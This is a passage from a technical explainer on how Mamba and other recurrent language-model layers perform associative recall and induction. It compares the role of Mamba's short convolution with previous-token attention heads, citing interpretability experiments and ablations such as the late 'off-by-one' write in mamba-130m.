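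They designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to include this variation. A random grammar generates each sequence by repeatedly replacing abstract symbols with strings of tokens and further symbols. The last token in each replacement is the parent of everything else produced in that step. The sequence therefore has a tree structure, but the model receives only the tokens. Each sequence ends with a query, which is one of its earlier tokens, and the model must predict that token's parent. The child is the key and the parent is the value, and the number of tokens between them depends on how the grammar expanded.

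With a vocabulary of 20 tokens and replacements of up to ten symbols, a standard Mamba of width 256 reached 92.19% accuracy on this task, against 80.94% for attention. The interventions gave much the same results as before. Attention and Based held the pair at the value token before the second layer, while Mamba recovered only when the intervention was at the query or the key. With 8,192 tokens, Mamba did more of the look-up in its second layer.

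Removing the convolution had made Mamba fail on associative recall, but on Treecall Mamba still reached 93.4% without it. The removal also changed the mechanism. Restoring the second layer's input at the value token now recovered the correct answer, as it does with attention. The first layer had joined the child to its parent, and the second had used the result. With no convolution, the state was the only part of the first layer that could have moved the information.

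The equations suggest why the state suits this task. Because the convolution's weights are fixed, a channel that delays its input by one token finds John when he is one word back and some other word when he isn't. Different channels can have different delays, but nothing in the filter chooses between them, and beyond three tokens there is nothing to choose from. The state update can treat each token differently. Suppose the first layer gives John a large step size and the words after him a small one. His entry then hardly fades, whether two words follow him or seven, and the layer can read John out at "chicken" without any record of the exact distance. (In Treecall the first layer has a harder job than this, because the trees are nested and several tokens can be waiting for their parents at once.)

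A model can evidently get many Treecall answers right from the statistics of the grammar, without recalling anything from the context. In a setting with 20 tokens and replacements of up to five symbols, one layer of attention reached 74.69%, although it can't perform induction. Two layers reached 96.25%. Arora and colleagues also kept some query-answer combinations out of training. On these, the accuracy of two-layer attention at width 256 fell from 95.62% to 68.12%, and Mamba appeared to rely on memorisation more than the other architectures did. The 93.4% could therefore include many educated guesses. The intervention is better evidence that the convolution-free model looks up the parent in context, because it measures how the answer changes when the key changes.

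The same route should work for associative recall. A first layer without a convolution could give every key a large step size and every value a small one, so that its state always held the latest key. At position 4 it would output C, and the second layer could store C with the 3. The failure on associative recall may therefore have more to do with training, including the choice of learning rate, than with what the architecture can express.

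### How the convolution differs from a head

A head can attend to any earlier position, while one convolution reaches back three tokens and two stacked convolutions reach back six. The head's longer reach doesn't help when the key and value are adjacent, but it would matter if the key were several words long or separated from its value by other text.

The convolution's fixed weights are also less of a handicap than they might seem. Although a head calculates its attention afresh for every text, a previous-token head has to produce the same pattern whatever the tokens are. It needs information about token order, which vectors called position embeddings supply. When Arora and colleagues trained attention without these embeddings, its accuracy on associative recall at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62%. The convolution has token order built in, and Mamba and the other attention-free models generally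 did worse with position embeddings than without them.

The head and the convolution also differ in how they handle the parts of a vector. A head applies one set of attention weights to everything it copies, and its matrices then place the copy in a separate part of the receiving vector. This keeps "the previous token was C" distinct from "this token is C". *Samba* (2024), a paper on a hybrid of Mamba and attention, describes the convolution as depthwise, meaning that each channel has its own filter. To keep the two tokens distinct, the input projection must first spread each token over channels that pass on the current token and channels that pass on the previous one. The projection and the convolution together therefore correspond to a previous-token head.

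The biggest practical difference from a previous-token head is that the convolution's output can be used within the same layer, so Koren and colleagues' construction needs only one layer. Arora and colleagues confirmed that one layer is enough for a trained Mamba but not for attention. On associative recall, a one-layer Mamba of width 256 reached 96.25% and a two-layer Mamba reached 91.25%, while one-layer attention and Based models failed to learn the task. They tested on only 320 sequences, so the gap between the two Mambas is weak evidence that a second layer hurts. Three-layer Mambas usually did the look-up in the first layer and occasionally in the last.

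### Earlier layers with a built-in shift

Olsson and colleagues had already tried building the shift into attention in 2022. They gave each head one extra trainable number, $\alpha$, and let it mix the key vector at each position with the one before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is close to 0, the key vector at position 4 is almost entirely that of C, and a query for C can find the 3 without relying on an earlier layer. The change is in effect a convolution two tokens wide, applied only to the keys and with the same weights for the whole head. One-layer Transformers normally develop very little in-context learning, but they did develop it with this change, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they did without the change. The experiment was part of the evidence that induction heads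 cause in-context learning, and it also showed that a simple local shift can replace the first head of the pair.

Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, built a similar shift into H3, an attention-free layer. For a single channel it computes

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three projections of the input, and each SSM, or state-space model, is a recurrence with a small state. The state of the shift model is a list of the most recent inputs. At every step each entry moves down one place and the new input goes in at the top. In its simplest form this amounts to a short convolution, and Gu and Dao describe it as one in their account of H3.

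In the running example, the shift delays the keys by one token, so at position 4 the layer multiplies the key projection of C by the value projection of 3. The diagonal model retains the product for the rest of the sequence. At position 9 the layer multiplies what it has retained by the query projection of C, which passes the 3 to the output. A single layer can therefore perform associative recall. Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford group behind H3, explains in a blog post that it designed the layer explicitly for this task and included the shift so that the model could compare tokens.

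H3 delays the keys but not the values. The released code of Mamba-2 has separate filters for the write vector, which makes it closer to H3 in this respect than the original Mamba is.

Fu and colleagues tested models on sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten. A two-layer H3 model answered 99.8% of queries correctly, and the better of two older state-space models answered 86.0%. H3 failed on the much larger task of Arora and colleagues, which had 32 pairs and 8,192 tokens. Like Hyena, H3 can combine neighbouring tokens, but this was not enough when there were many pairs to distinguish.

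### Does this count as induction?

Arora and colleagues conclude in their revised paper that Mamba does perform induction, in two stages. The convolution associates the key with the value, and the state update then retrieves the value at the query. Whether they are right depends on which features of an induction head one considers essential.

Mamba doesn't meet a strict definition based on the Transformer's two-layer circuit, because it needs only one layer and, in nine of the ten models, the key wasn't at the value token. It also fits part of Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition poorly. They require a head to attend to the token that followed the earlier C, which is the 3 at position 4. In the nine models, the corresponding weight from the query would be on position 5, where the token is F.

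But the number of layers seems a poor reason not to call this induction, since Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models also performed it, by mixing neighbouring keys. If induction means joining A to B when they appear, and returning B after matching a later A, these Mambas perform it, and the convolution does the work of the previous-token head.

A more serious reservation is that the mechanism may not be general. An induction head can continue a repeated passage of random tokens, where each token is both the value for the token before it and the key for the token after it. In Arora and colleagues' associative recall task, no token is both a key and a value, and the models make one prediction per sequence. The models could have learned only to store letters with digits. The experiments show that the convolution can replace a previous-token head in this restricted form of induction, but not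 that Mamba copies ordinary text in the same way.

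## Can Mamba recall without the convolution?

Without a convolution, a single Mamba layer can't store the 3 under the address C, because its input at position 4 contains only the 3.

If the layer also has no decay, recall is impossible. Its state is then a sum with one term per token, so it doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. The contexts A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 and A 3 C 2 F 9 D 1 produce the same state, but the query C should return 3 after the first context and 2 after the second. The layer can only guess among the values in the context, as Koren and colleagues' layer did once it had neither decay nor a convolution that reached the previous token.

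Decay weakens this argument, because each token shrinks everything already in the state. If every token multiplies the old state by the same factor $a$, by position 9 the first C has shrunk to $a^6$ of its original strength and the 3 to $a^5$. A model could in principle find the token that has shrunk one step less than C and return it, but a later nonlinear step would have to make the comparison, because the read-out and the output projection only add entries together. Neighbouring strengths also become harder to tell apart as the context grows.

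### Passing the previous token to a second layer

Recall is simpler with two layers. If the first layer can carry C to position 4, the second can store the 3 under C. The first layer can do this by using large step sizes for keys and small ones for values, but it must then distinguish keys from values. It can also do this without distinguishing them, by forgetting quickly.

Suppose the first layer's step size is 1 at every token, and its write and read vectors match for all tokens. A channel with $A = -1$ then keeps 37% of its old content at each step. At position 4 it returns the 3 at full strength, C at 37%, 2 at 14% and A at 5%. A channel with $A = -16$ keeps almost nothing from earlier steps, so it returns only the 3. The output projection can subtract the second channel's output from the first's, which removes the 3 and leaves mostly C. The block adds the result to the representation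 at position 4, which already contains the 3, so the second layer receives both C and the 3.

A Mamba with two or more layers therefore doesn't need the convolution in principle, but training may rarely produce one that recalls without it. Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models without a convolution, and these failed on associative recall. Similar models solved Treecall by using the first layer's state in place of the convolution. A poorly chosen learning rate could cause a failure like the one on associative recall.

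### How much depends on the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) tested how much it matters for recall. They trained models on MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, at six widths from 64 to 2,048 and four sequence lengths, from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs. They ran a separate learning-rate sweep for every combination of model, width and length, with three random seeds, and reported the best accuracy. The study took more than 3,000 training runs.

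Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most of them and almost perfectly at a few. Okpekpe and Orvieto call the working window "extremely narrow", but they show it only in plots, without numerical limits. *Zoology* used a coarser set of learning rates and missed the window. With finer steps, two-layer Mambas solved MQAR on sequences much longer than the model width, which they had seemed unable to do.

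They then removed parts from one-layer models. Each layer in these models includes a small feed-forward network after the Mamba block, and that network could do the nonlinear comparison that the decay route needs. The complete Mamba reached 99%, and removing either the convolution or the gate alone reduced this to 98%.

This is the strongest evidence that Mamba can recall without its convolution, and it is surprising that one layer was enough. But the evidence is incomplete. Okpekpe and Orvieto don't report the width, sequence length or number of pairs for the ablation, and the decay route should be much easier with 4 pairs than with 64. They didn't use interventions to find out how the convolution-free model links a key to its value. They also report only that model's best accuracy, so the window of usable learning rates may be even narrower without the convolution.

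In the same experiment, one layer of attention scored 2% without a convolution. Adding one to the input of its key vectors raised the score to 99%, while adding one to the input of its query vectors left it at 2%. This fits Olsson and colleagues' result with shifted key vectors. A convolution on the values alone also gave 99%, which is harder to explain. If the filter covers only earlier tokens, the value vector at position 3, where the key matches the query, can't contain the next token, 3. A filter that also covered the next token would avoid this problem, but Okpekpe and Orvieto don't specify which kind they used.

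### Why training might fail

Decay is one possible reason for the narrow window. By position 9, the contribution of position 4 has been multiplied by the decay factors of positions 5 through 9. If each factor is one half, only 3% of the contribution remains. The gradient for the write at position 4 shrinks by the same factor, so a layer that forgets too quickly at the start of training gets little signal to remember longer.

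Okpekpe and Orvieto offer this as a hypothesis and credit the point about decay to Trockman and colleagues, whose 2024 paper, *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, addressed the problem through the starting weights. DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture with no decay in its basic form, provides some indirect support. In the learning-rate sweeps, it was about as robust as a Transformer, while Mamba-2 was only slightly more stable than the original Mamba. But DeltaNet also writes to its state differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decay.

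Failures at copying a whole string also depended on the shape of the model. A 12-layer Mamba of width 1,024 scored 0%. Doubling the layers raised this to 16%, but widening the model to the same parameter count instead raised it to 100%. A failure at one size and learning rate is therefore weak evidence that an architecture can't do the task.

### Adding and removing the convolution in a small layer

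*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) compared several recurrent layers with and without a convolution under tighter control. It is a preliminary report that hasn't been peer reviewed. Each model had one layer, a width of 32, about 29,000 parameters and 1,024 numbers in its state. The convolution was four tokens wide and added about 500 parameters but nothing to the recurrent state.

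The hardest setting had 32 pairs. Guessing at random among all possible values would score about 0.04, and guessing among only the values present would score about 0.07. The first two columns below show accuracy at a shared learning rate, averaged over at least ten random seeds. The last two show the best result from a sweep of three learning rates with five seeds each.

| Layer | No convolution | With convolution | No convolution, tuned | With convolution, tuned |
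|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 reference | 0.151 | 0.592 | 0.172 | not reported |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 | 0.870 | 0.999 |

Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet with a decay factor. At the shared learning rate, the convolution improves recall by roughly the same amount in Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. Tuning the learning rate recovers most of that gain without the convolution in Gated DeltaNet, but hardly any of it in Mamba-2. According to Boesch and Wee, *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun et al., 2025) also found that many linear recurrent layers fail at recall without their convolutions. That paper is about how much of its memory a layer uses, but a layer can use all of its memory and still fail at recall if it stores the tokens without recording which ones belong together.

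Boesch and Wee used a rebinding control to check that a high score reflects recall. They rearranged the values among the keys and gave the new sequence to the trained model, but counted only the old values as correct. If the context changes from A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 to A 9 C 1 F 2 D 3, a model that retrieves the value of C should answer 1, which is marked wrong because the old value was 3. A model that favours 3 for some other reason would keep its score. The score of Gated DeltaNet with the convolution fell from 0.983 to 0.037, the level of random guessing. The control shows that the model uses the pairing of keys and values, but not how it stores the pairing.

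Mamba-2's score of 0.172 without the convolution may be well below what it can achieve. Boesch and Wee wrote their own simple version of the layer to run on ordinary hardware, and it trains less well than the official one. With the convolution and the same state size, their version scored 0.592, while the official implementation scored 0.867 at the shared learning rate and 0.955 after tuning. They report no result for the official version without its convolution.

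The position of the answer also makes this test unusually hard without a convolution. In the usual form of MQAR, the model answers at the query, where the read vector can depend on C. Here a blank token follows the query, and the model answers at the blank. A one-layer model without a convolution computes its read vector there from the blank alone, so the vector is the same for every query. The convolution makes each key available at its value's position and the query available at the blank. Some of the improvement from 0.151 to 0.592 may therefore come from access to the query. Applying the convolution only to what the layer writes would separate the two effects.

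### How DeltaNet can link two tokens in one layer

The score of 0.870 for a single layer without a convolution seems to contradict the argument at the start of this section. But that argument depends on a property of Mamba, whose write term ignores what is already in the state. DeltaNet reads the state before it writes. If $k_t$ is the address, $v_t$ the content, $\beta_t$ the write strength and $a_t$ the decay factor, gated DeltaNet's update is

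$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - a_t S_{t-1} k_t\big)\,k_t^\top$$

The layer looks up the current address in the old state and writes the difference between what it finds and the new content. This update, called the delta rule, is usually used to replace an outdated value.

It can also connect neighbouring tokens. At position 4, the layer looks up the address of the 3 in a state that has just received C. If the two addresses overlap, the look-up returns some of C's content, which the layer then subtracts under the address of the 3. The state now contains a term that combines C with 3, even though no single input contained both tokens.

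This term is the wrong way round for a simple look-up, because it has C as the content and 3 as the address. Expanding the update also shows that later tokens can change how much of the 3's own content is in the state, but earlier ones can't, so that amount is the same whether C or A came before the 3. The change that the 3 makes to C's entry must therefore identify the pair, and the model has to recover the answer, 3, from that change. The delta rule makes the tuned result possible but doesn't explain how the model does this, and Boesch and Wee don't investigate it.

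Mamba's decay leaves a similar but cruder mark, because the step size at the 3 determines how much C's entry shrinks. In Mamba-2, the amount of shrinkage is one number per head, while in the original Mamba it can differ across the channels and columns of the state. DeltaNet's mark also has a direction, given by the address of the 3. If models without a convolution rely on these marks, layers that can leave more detailed marks should recall better.

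Other results from the experiment fit this prediction. Boesch and Wee also tested a layer based on RWKV-7, a recurrent architecture with a separate decay factor for each column of its state and a removal term similar to the delta rule. With no convolution in either layer, the RWKV-7 layer scored 0.653 with the removal term and 0.390 without it, while Mamba-2, which has a single decay factor per head, scored 0.151. Adding the convolution raised the two RWKV-7 scores to 0.992 and 0.958, so the removal term made little difference once the layer had a direct way to combine neighbouring tokens. The comparison with Mamba-2 is less reliable because the layers also differ in other ways.

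An experimenter could test this idea directly by letting the 3 write its own content as usual, but replacing its effect on the old state with the effect a 7 would have had. If the model identifies pairs by these marks, its answer should move towards 7.

### Why the results for Mamba disagree

Okpekpe and Orvieto report 98% for a one-layer Mamba without a convolution, but Boesch and Wee report 17% at best. Both groups varied the learning rate, so tuning can't explain all of this gap, although Boesch and Wee tried only three values.

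Size probably explains part of it. The narrowest Mamba that Okpekpe and Orvieto trained was twice as wide as the layers in the factorial experiment, and the widest was 64 times as wide. Boesch and Wee themselves say that at a width of 128 every layer solved every setting. The number of pairs matters too. With 8 pairs, their Mamba-2 without a convolution scored 0.582, against 0.125 for guessing among the eight values, but with 16 pairs it scored only 0.230. The layer can evidently extract some information about the pairing without a convolution, but not enough when there are many pairs and the state is small.

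The two groups also tested different versions of Mamba. The original has more varied decay, so it could leave more detailed marks. The task usually used to test it also lets the model answer at the query, which avoids the blank-token problem. Running both versions on both forms of the task, with the same width and number of pairs, would show which of these differences matters most.

A one-layer Mamba doesn't need the convolution to recall, but the convolution provides a more direct solution that works with a smaller state. It is still unclear how well a model can learn to recall without it. Deeper models have less need for a separate convolution because earlier layers can pass information about the previous token to later ones.

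### Mamba-3 removes the convolution

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe a successor to Mamba-2 that has no separate short convolution. The team includes Gu and Dao. They changed the state update so that each step also uses the previous token's input. Leaving aside another change, which makes the state rotate as well as fade, the update for a single channel is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\big[\lambda_t B_t x_t + (1-\lambda_t)\,A_t B_{t-1}x_{t-1}\big]$$

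Here $\lambda_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. When $\lambda_t = 1$, the last term disappears and the update is the same as in Mamba-2. Lahoti and colleagues describe the bracketed sum as a convolution two tokens wide inside the recurrence.

This convolution blends two finished writes, whereas the short convolution in Koren and colleagues' construction blends the tokens before the layer forms the write. At position 4, the new update therefore adds C under the address of C and 3 under the address of 3. To store 3 under the address of C, it would have to multiply the write vector from position 3 by the content from position 4, and the formula has no such product.

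Mamba-3 also adds a learned constant, or bias, to both the write vector and the read vector, and this new component could help more. The two-layer route needs a first layer whose write and read vectors match each other regardless of the tokens, and the biases supply such a match. With fast decay, they would let an early layer pass the most recent tokens to the next layer. Lahoti and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the biases make the layer behave more like a convolution.

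In the Mamba-3 ablations, the biases also matter more than the new update. With 440 million parameters, the complete model had a perplexity of 15.72 on held-out text. Returning to the old update while keeping the biases raised it only to 15.81, whereas removing the biases while keeping the new update raised it to 16.49. Removing both raised it to 16.68. Adding a short convolution to the complete model raised perplexity slightly, to 15.85. So Mamba-3 doesn't benefit from a separate convolution when predicting ordinary text, and the new update contributes little to making the convolution unnecessary.

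These figures measure overall prediction, and only a small share of tokens in ordinary text depend on recall. Lahoti and colleagues tested retrieval separately, in models with 1.5 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to read a long text with a single fact hidden in it and give that fact at the end. In texts of 2,048 tokens, the basic Mamba-3 found the fact in 95.4% of cases and Mamba-2 in 53.8%. But when the task was to extract information from semi-structured web pages, Mamba-3 scored 28.5%, Mamba-2 30.7%, and a Transformer 48.9%.

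In an independent comparison, *Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026) reports similar results for a single fact. The researchers trained their own Mamba-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 93.6% on the same kind of test with about 2,000 tokens and 38.4% when the text contained several keys. KDA, a competing delta-rule model, scored 38.8% with several keys, so the difficulty isn't specific to Mamba-3.

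The retrieval scores show that a deep Mamba can recall information from text without a separate short convolution. It is unclear which component took over the convolution's role in recall, because Lahoti and colleagues report only perplexity, rather than retrieval scores, for the versions with and without each component. Mamba-3's rotating state may also contribute to retrieval, since it changes how the write and read vectors match.

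## How does a Mamba trained on text copy, and why does it write the pair one token late?

Unlike the small models, a model trained on text can't rely on separate sets of keys and values. It also has many more layers that might do the copying.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, seem to have been the first to trace induction through a Mamba trained on text. They used mamba-130m, an openly available model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers, trained on a large public text collection called the Pile. They found that one layer is mainly responsible for induction. Its short convolution brings A and B together, and its state holds the pair until A comes up again. But the layer writes the pair into its state one token later than it needs to, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

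### Tracing a pair through the layers

Wang and colleagues generated random sequences with the pattern [A][B] ... [A], in which the second A came 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens after the first. They measured how each intervention changed the logit of B, which is the score the model gives B before it turns its scores into probabilities. If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 9 divides the odds of B by about 8,000. They averaged each result over 128 sequences.

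The sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C illustrates their steps. The value 3 is at position 4, and the F after it is at position 5.

They first looked for the layer that holds the pair. They made a second input with a different value (in the example, A 2 C 7 F 9 D 1 C). From the run on that input, they saved one layer's state at position 8, just before the query, and substituted it for the same state in the original run. Path patching let this change reach the output by any route except through the states of other layers. Patching layer 17 (counting from 0) lowered the logit of the correct answer by 8 to 10 points, while patching layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2 points.

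To find out when the pair enters layer 17's state, they replaced that layer's convolution outputs one position at a time. Replacing the output at position 4, where the value is, changed the logit by no more than 0.01, while replacing the output at position 5 lowered it by 9 to 17 points. Replacing the outputs at positions 6 and 7 had little effect.

Wang and colleagues next tested which tokens affect the convolution's output at position 5, where its window covers F, 3, C and 2. When they changed the value from 3 to 7, replacing the convolution's input at position 4 lowered the logit by 9 to 15 points. When they changed the key instead, as in A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 C, replacing the input at position 3 lowered the logit by 8 to 11 points. So the output at position 5 depends on both C and 3.

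The table shows the average change in the logit of B at each distance between the two As.

| Activation replaced | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of layer 17 before the query | −9.65 | −8.09 | −8.73 | −10.16 | −8.44 |
| State of layer 20 before the query | −2.02 | −1.81 | −1.48 | −0.99 | −0.66 |
| State of layer 12 before the query | 0.63 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −2.18 | −1.94 |
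| Layer 17, convolution output at the value | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Layer 17, convolution output one token after the value | −9.69 | −11.25 | −16.84 | −10.64 | −9.13 |
| Layer 17, convolution input at the value (value changed) | −9.11 | −15.17 | −13.95 | −13.71 | −9.50 |
| Layer 17, convolution input at the key (key changed) | −8.27 | −9.44 | −11.35 | −9.07 | −8.96 |
| Layer 17, convolution input at the value (key changed) | −0.88 | −0.52 | 0.72 | −1.50 | −0.54 |

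The last row helps to show that layer 17's own convolution joins the pair. An earlier layer could instead have copied C to position 4, as a previous-token head does, leaving layer 17 only to store the pair. Arora and colleagues found a two-layer route of this kind in small Mambas without convolutions, and suggest that it may explain some observations of Mambas trained on text. If mamba-130m worked this way, changing the key and replacing the input at position 4 should have lowered the logit sharply. Instead, the logit changed by at most 1.5 points, and at one distance it rose. Nearly all the relevant information about C is therefore still at position 3 when layer 17 begins. Boesch and Wee call Mamba's induction "convolution-borne", which fits this model too.

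The effect of layer 17 is about as large at 128 tokens as at 8, so its state evidently keeps the pair over that range. The effect of layer 20 shrinks by two thirds. Wang and colleagues describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but at the two longest distances layer 12 lowers the logit by about 2 points, more than layer 20 does. Layer 12 may contribute when the gap is long, but it is hard to tell because the results include no measure of spread and each condition has its own random sequences. Differences of a few points between rows may therefore mean little.

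Wang and colleagues followed both the key and the value, whereas Arora and colleagues followed only the key in their small models. But Wang and colleagues replaced the convolution's entire output, so their experiment doesn't show whether the key or the value sets the address.

Wang and colleagues also report only how far the score of the correct answer falls, not whether the score of the substituted value rises. They didn't intervene on the read vector at the query. They conclude that Mamba and the Transformer implement the same induction algorithm, but their experiments support this better for storing the pair than for looking it up.

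### The late write

In mamba-130m, the model writes the pair into its state at the token after the value. Wang and colleagues call this late write the "off-by-one" motif.

Their paper is inconsistent about where the write happens. Its description of the experiments puts the write at the token after B, but a later passage places the merging of information "at token B1", which would be the value. The patching results in the appendix show that the first position is correct. Replacing the convolution's output at the value has practically no effect, while replacing it one token later removes 9 points or more. The later passage also describes writing B "without *delay*" as something Mamba could have done but doesn't, so "at token B1" is probably a slip.

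The next table compares where different models bring the key and the value together.

| Model | Where the pair comes together | Position in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with induction heads | At the value | 4 | Interventions between layers |
| Linear layer of Koren and colleagues | At the value | 4 | Construction and trained weights |
| One small Mamba of Arora and colleagues | At the value | 4 | Restoring the key after the convolution |
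| Nine small Mambas of Arora and colleagues | At the next key | 5 | Restoring the key after the convolution |
| mamba-130m, studied by Wang and colleagues | At the token after the value | 5 | Path patching of key and value |

In associative recall, the token after a value is normally the next key, so the nine small Mambas and mamba-130m use the same position. The two results support each other because they come from different groups, using models of different sizes trained on different data. However, the nine small models move the key in their first layer, while mamba-130m does it about three quarters of the way through the network.

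Even with the delay, Mamba can write the pair in time to recall it. A key can recur directly after its value at the earliest, as in C 3 C. At the second C, the window covers all three tokens, so the layer can write the pair there. Mamba updates its state before reading from it, so it can return the 3 in the same step.

Writing each pair one token late should also work for copying longer passages, although Wang and colleagues tested only single pairs. Suppose a text contains P Q R S. The layer stores P-Q when it reaches R, and Q-R when it reaches S. If P appears again later, the layer retrieves Q, and once Q has appeared, the layer retrieves R.

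Writing the pair late has a small drawback, because the convolution's window at position 5 also includes F, which is unrelated to the pair. The layer has to keep F out of the address, and the output projection has to ignore it in the content. The window at position 4 doesn't include F, though both windows reach back to the 2 before the pair.

Because of this delay, an experimenter who replaced the convolution's output only at the value would wrongly conclude that layer 17 plays no part in copying.

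### The same delay for names

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, by Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, reports a similar delay in mamba-370m, a larger model with 48 layers. One test text introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then says that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone, and the model should continue with Lucas.

The delay first appeared as a correlation in layer 39. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared what each token adds to the layer's state with the state at other tokens. The additions that stood out came one token after each name, for instance at the "and" after Lucas. An earlier layer might have copied the name to the next position, or the convolution in layer 39 might have shifted it.

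The convolution's output is a sum of terms, one for each token in the window. At the "and" after Lucas, one term comes from "and" and another from Lucas, one position back. The name would be in the term for "and" if an earlier layer had already moved it, but in the term for the previous position if the convolution in layer 39 moves it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced one term at a time with its value from a text containing a different name. The results pointed to the term for the previous position, so layer 39 does the shifting itself.

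They also noticed that one of the filter's four weights, the one for the token three positions back, is always zero in this model, and they suspect a bug in the training code. The convolution can therefore use only the current token and the two before it. If mamba-130m has the same defect, its layers can bring a key and an adjacent value together only at the value or one token later.

Wang and colleagues found the delay on a similar task with two names. They replaced both names, then patched the convolution's output at every layer and position. For each patch, they measured the difference between the two names' scores. The outputs that changed this difference were always at the token directly after a name.

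A layer doesn't need a shift just to store a name, so the delay may be a general feature of how these models write to their state, not specific to pairs.

### What the similarity of states can and can't show

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the induction circuit in a larger Mamba or in Mamba-2. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examine induction in a text-trained Mamba, but with a much less direct method. They give the model sequences in which a passage repeats, and measure the cosine similarity between its recurrent states at matching positions in the two copies. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

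They find that the matched states are very similar, and interpret this as recognition of the repeated pattern. They also report that induction needs longer contexts to emerge in Mamba than in a Transformer, and that it gets stronger with repetition. They attribute this strengthening to the size of the state, which increases as the context gets longer.

Both observations could have other causes. A state that fades slowly keeps much of its content from one position to another, so two states can be similar whether or not the text repeats. Matching positions also follow the same recent tokens, so the latest writes will be alike even in a model that never uses them. And a state that adds content faster than it fades will grow on any text. Connecting the similarity with induction would at least require comparing it with the similarity at equally distant positions that don't match. Even then, the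 comparison would show only that the state contains something about the repetition, not that the output depends on it.

Mamba-130m can use a stored pair without a long or repeated context. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, replacing layer 17's state lowered the logit by almost 10 points when the key had occurred only once before, 8 tokens earlier. Longer or repeated contexts may strengthen the effect.

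Elsewhere in their paper, Mohan and colleagues multiplied selected activations in layer 20 of a Mamba with 130 million parameters by 2 or 5, which raised its score for finding a fact hidden in a long text from 84% to 92%. Layer 20 also had some effect on induction in the path-patching results. But amplifying hundreds of activations at once can improve retrieval for many reasons, and it doesn't show where the layer writes a pair. The similarity analysis doesn't show this either, since matched states would be just as similar whether the layer wrote the pair early or late.

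### Is the late write necessary?

Small models can recall without writing the pair late. A late write requires a filter at least three tokens wide, but Koren and colleagues' linear layer recalled perfectly with a two-token filter, and the accuracy of Arora and colleagues' two-layer Mambas rose sharply at that same width.

Arora and colleagues found no sign of the pair in the value between the two layers in any of the models whose filter width they varied. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the two-layer case, in which the first layer joins C and 3 at position 4 and passes the pair on for the second layer's filter to shift to position 5.

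The models therefore seem to tend to write the pair late without needing to. But the evidence comes from small models on an artificial task, and a deep model trained on text might depend on the delay. Retraining mamba-130m with two-token filters would test this. If it then performed induction as well as before while writing each pair at the value, it wouldn't need the delay either.

### What might cause the delay

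Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso know why the delay occurs. At least three explanations are plausible, and the existing results count against some more than others.

Writing one token late might help because the layer can use that extra token. In the original Mamba, the step size at position 5 depends on everything in the convolution's window, so the F could influence how strongly the layer stores C-3. In ordinary text, the next token often carries useful information, such as whether the value was a whole word or only the first piece of one.

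This can't easily explain the small models, however. In the associative recall task of Arora and colleagues, the next key gives no information about which value belongs to C or whether C will be the query. Delaying the write until that key arrives therefore has no benefit, yet nine out of ten models wrote late. The results for names don't fit well either. When a name consists of several tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the prominent addition to the state comes right after the first token, so layer 39 doesn't delay the write until the name ends.

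A more promising explanation is that the original Mamba uses the same convolved signal, $\hat{x}_t$, for everything. Suppose a layer writes each pair at its value. The channels that carry the current token then have two jobs at position 4. They supply the 3 as content, and they also supply the read vector, because in ordinary text the 3 may itself be a key with an earlier continuation. With a late write, these jobs fall to different tokens in the window:

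| Token in the window | Job if the layer writes at the value | Job if the layer writes late |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | Content and read vector | Read vector |
| One token back | Write vector | Content |
| Two tokens back | None | Write vector |

Separating the content from the read vector might make both easier to learn, because a channel's filter and its SiLU would no longer have to suit two uses. But the layer has to divide its channels among three delays instead of two, leaving fewer for each.

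The names give this idea some support. If the current token is used mainly for lookup, the content should come from one token back even when the layer has no pair to join, as it does in both models. But the layer may also need an address for each name, which it could take from the following comma or "and". Sharing one signal doesn't force a model to write late, since the linear layer of Koren and colleagues also shares it and recalls perfectly. However, that layer had no SiLU, and its filter was too narrow for it to write late.

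The delay could also be an accident of training. A layer with a four-token filter and random starting weights leaves a faint trace of the pair at positions 4, 5 and 6. Training might strengthen only one of these traces, even if none is better than the others. Different models would then probably settle on different positions. If positions 4 and 5 were equally likely, the chance of nine or more models out of ten settling on position 5 would be about 1%. The ten models share an architecture and a task, so they aren't fully independent, but their agreement suggests that something favours the later position.

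### How to find out

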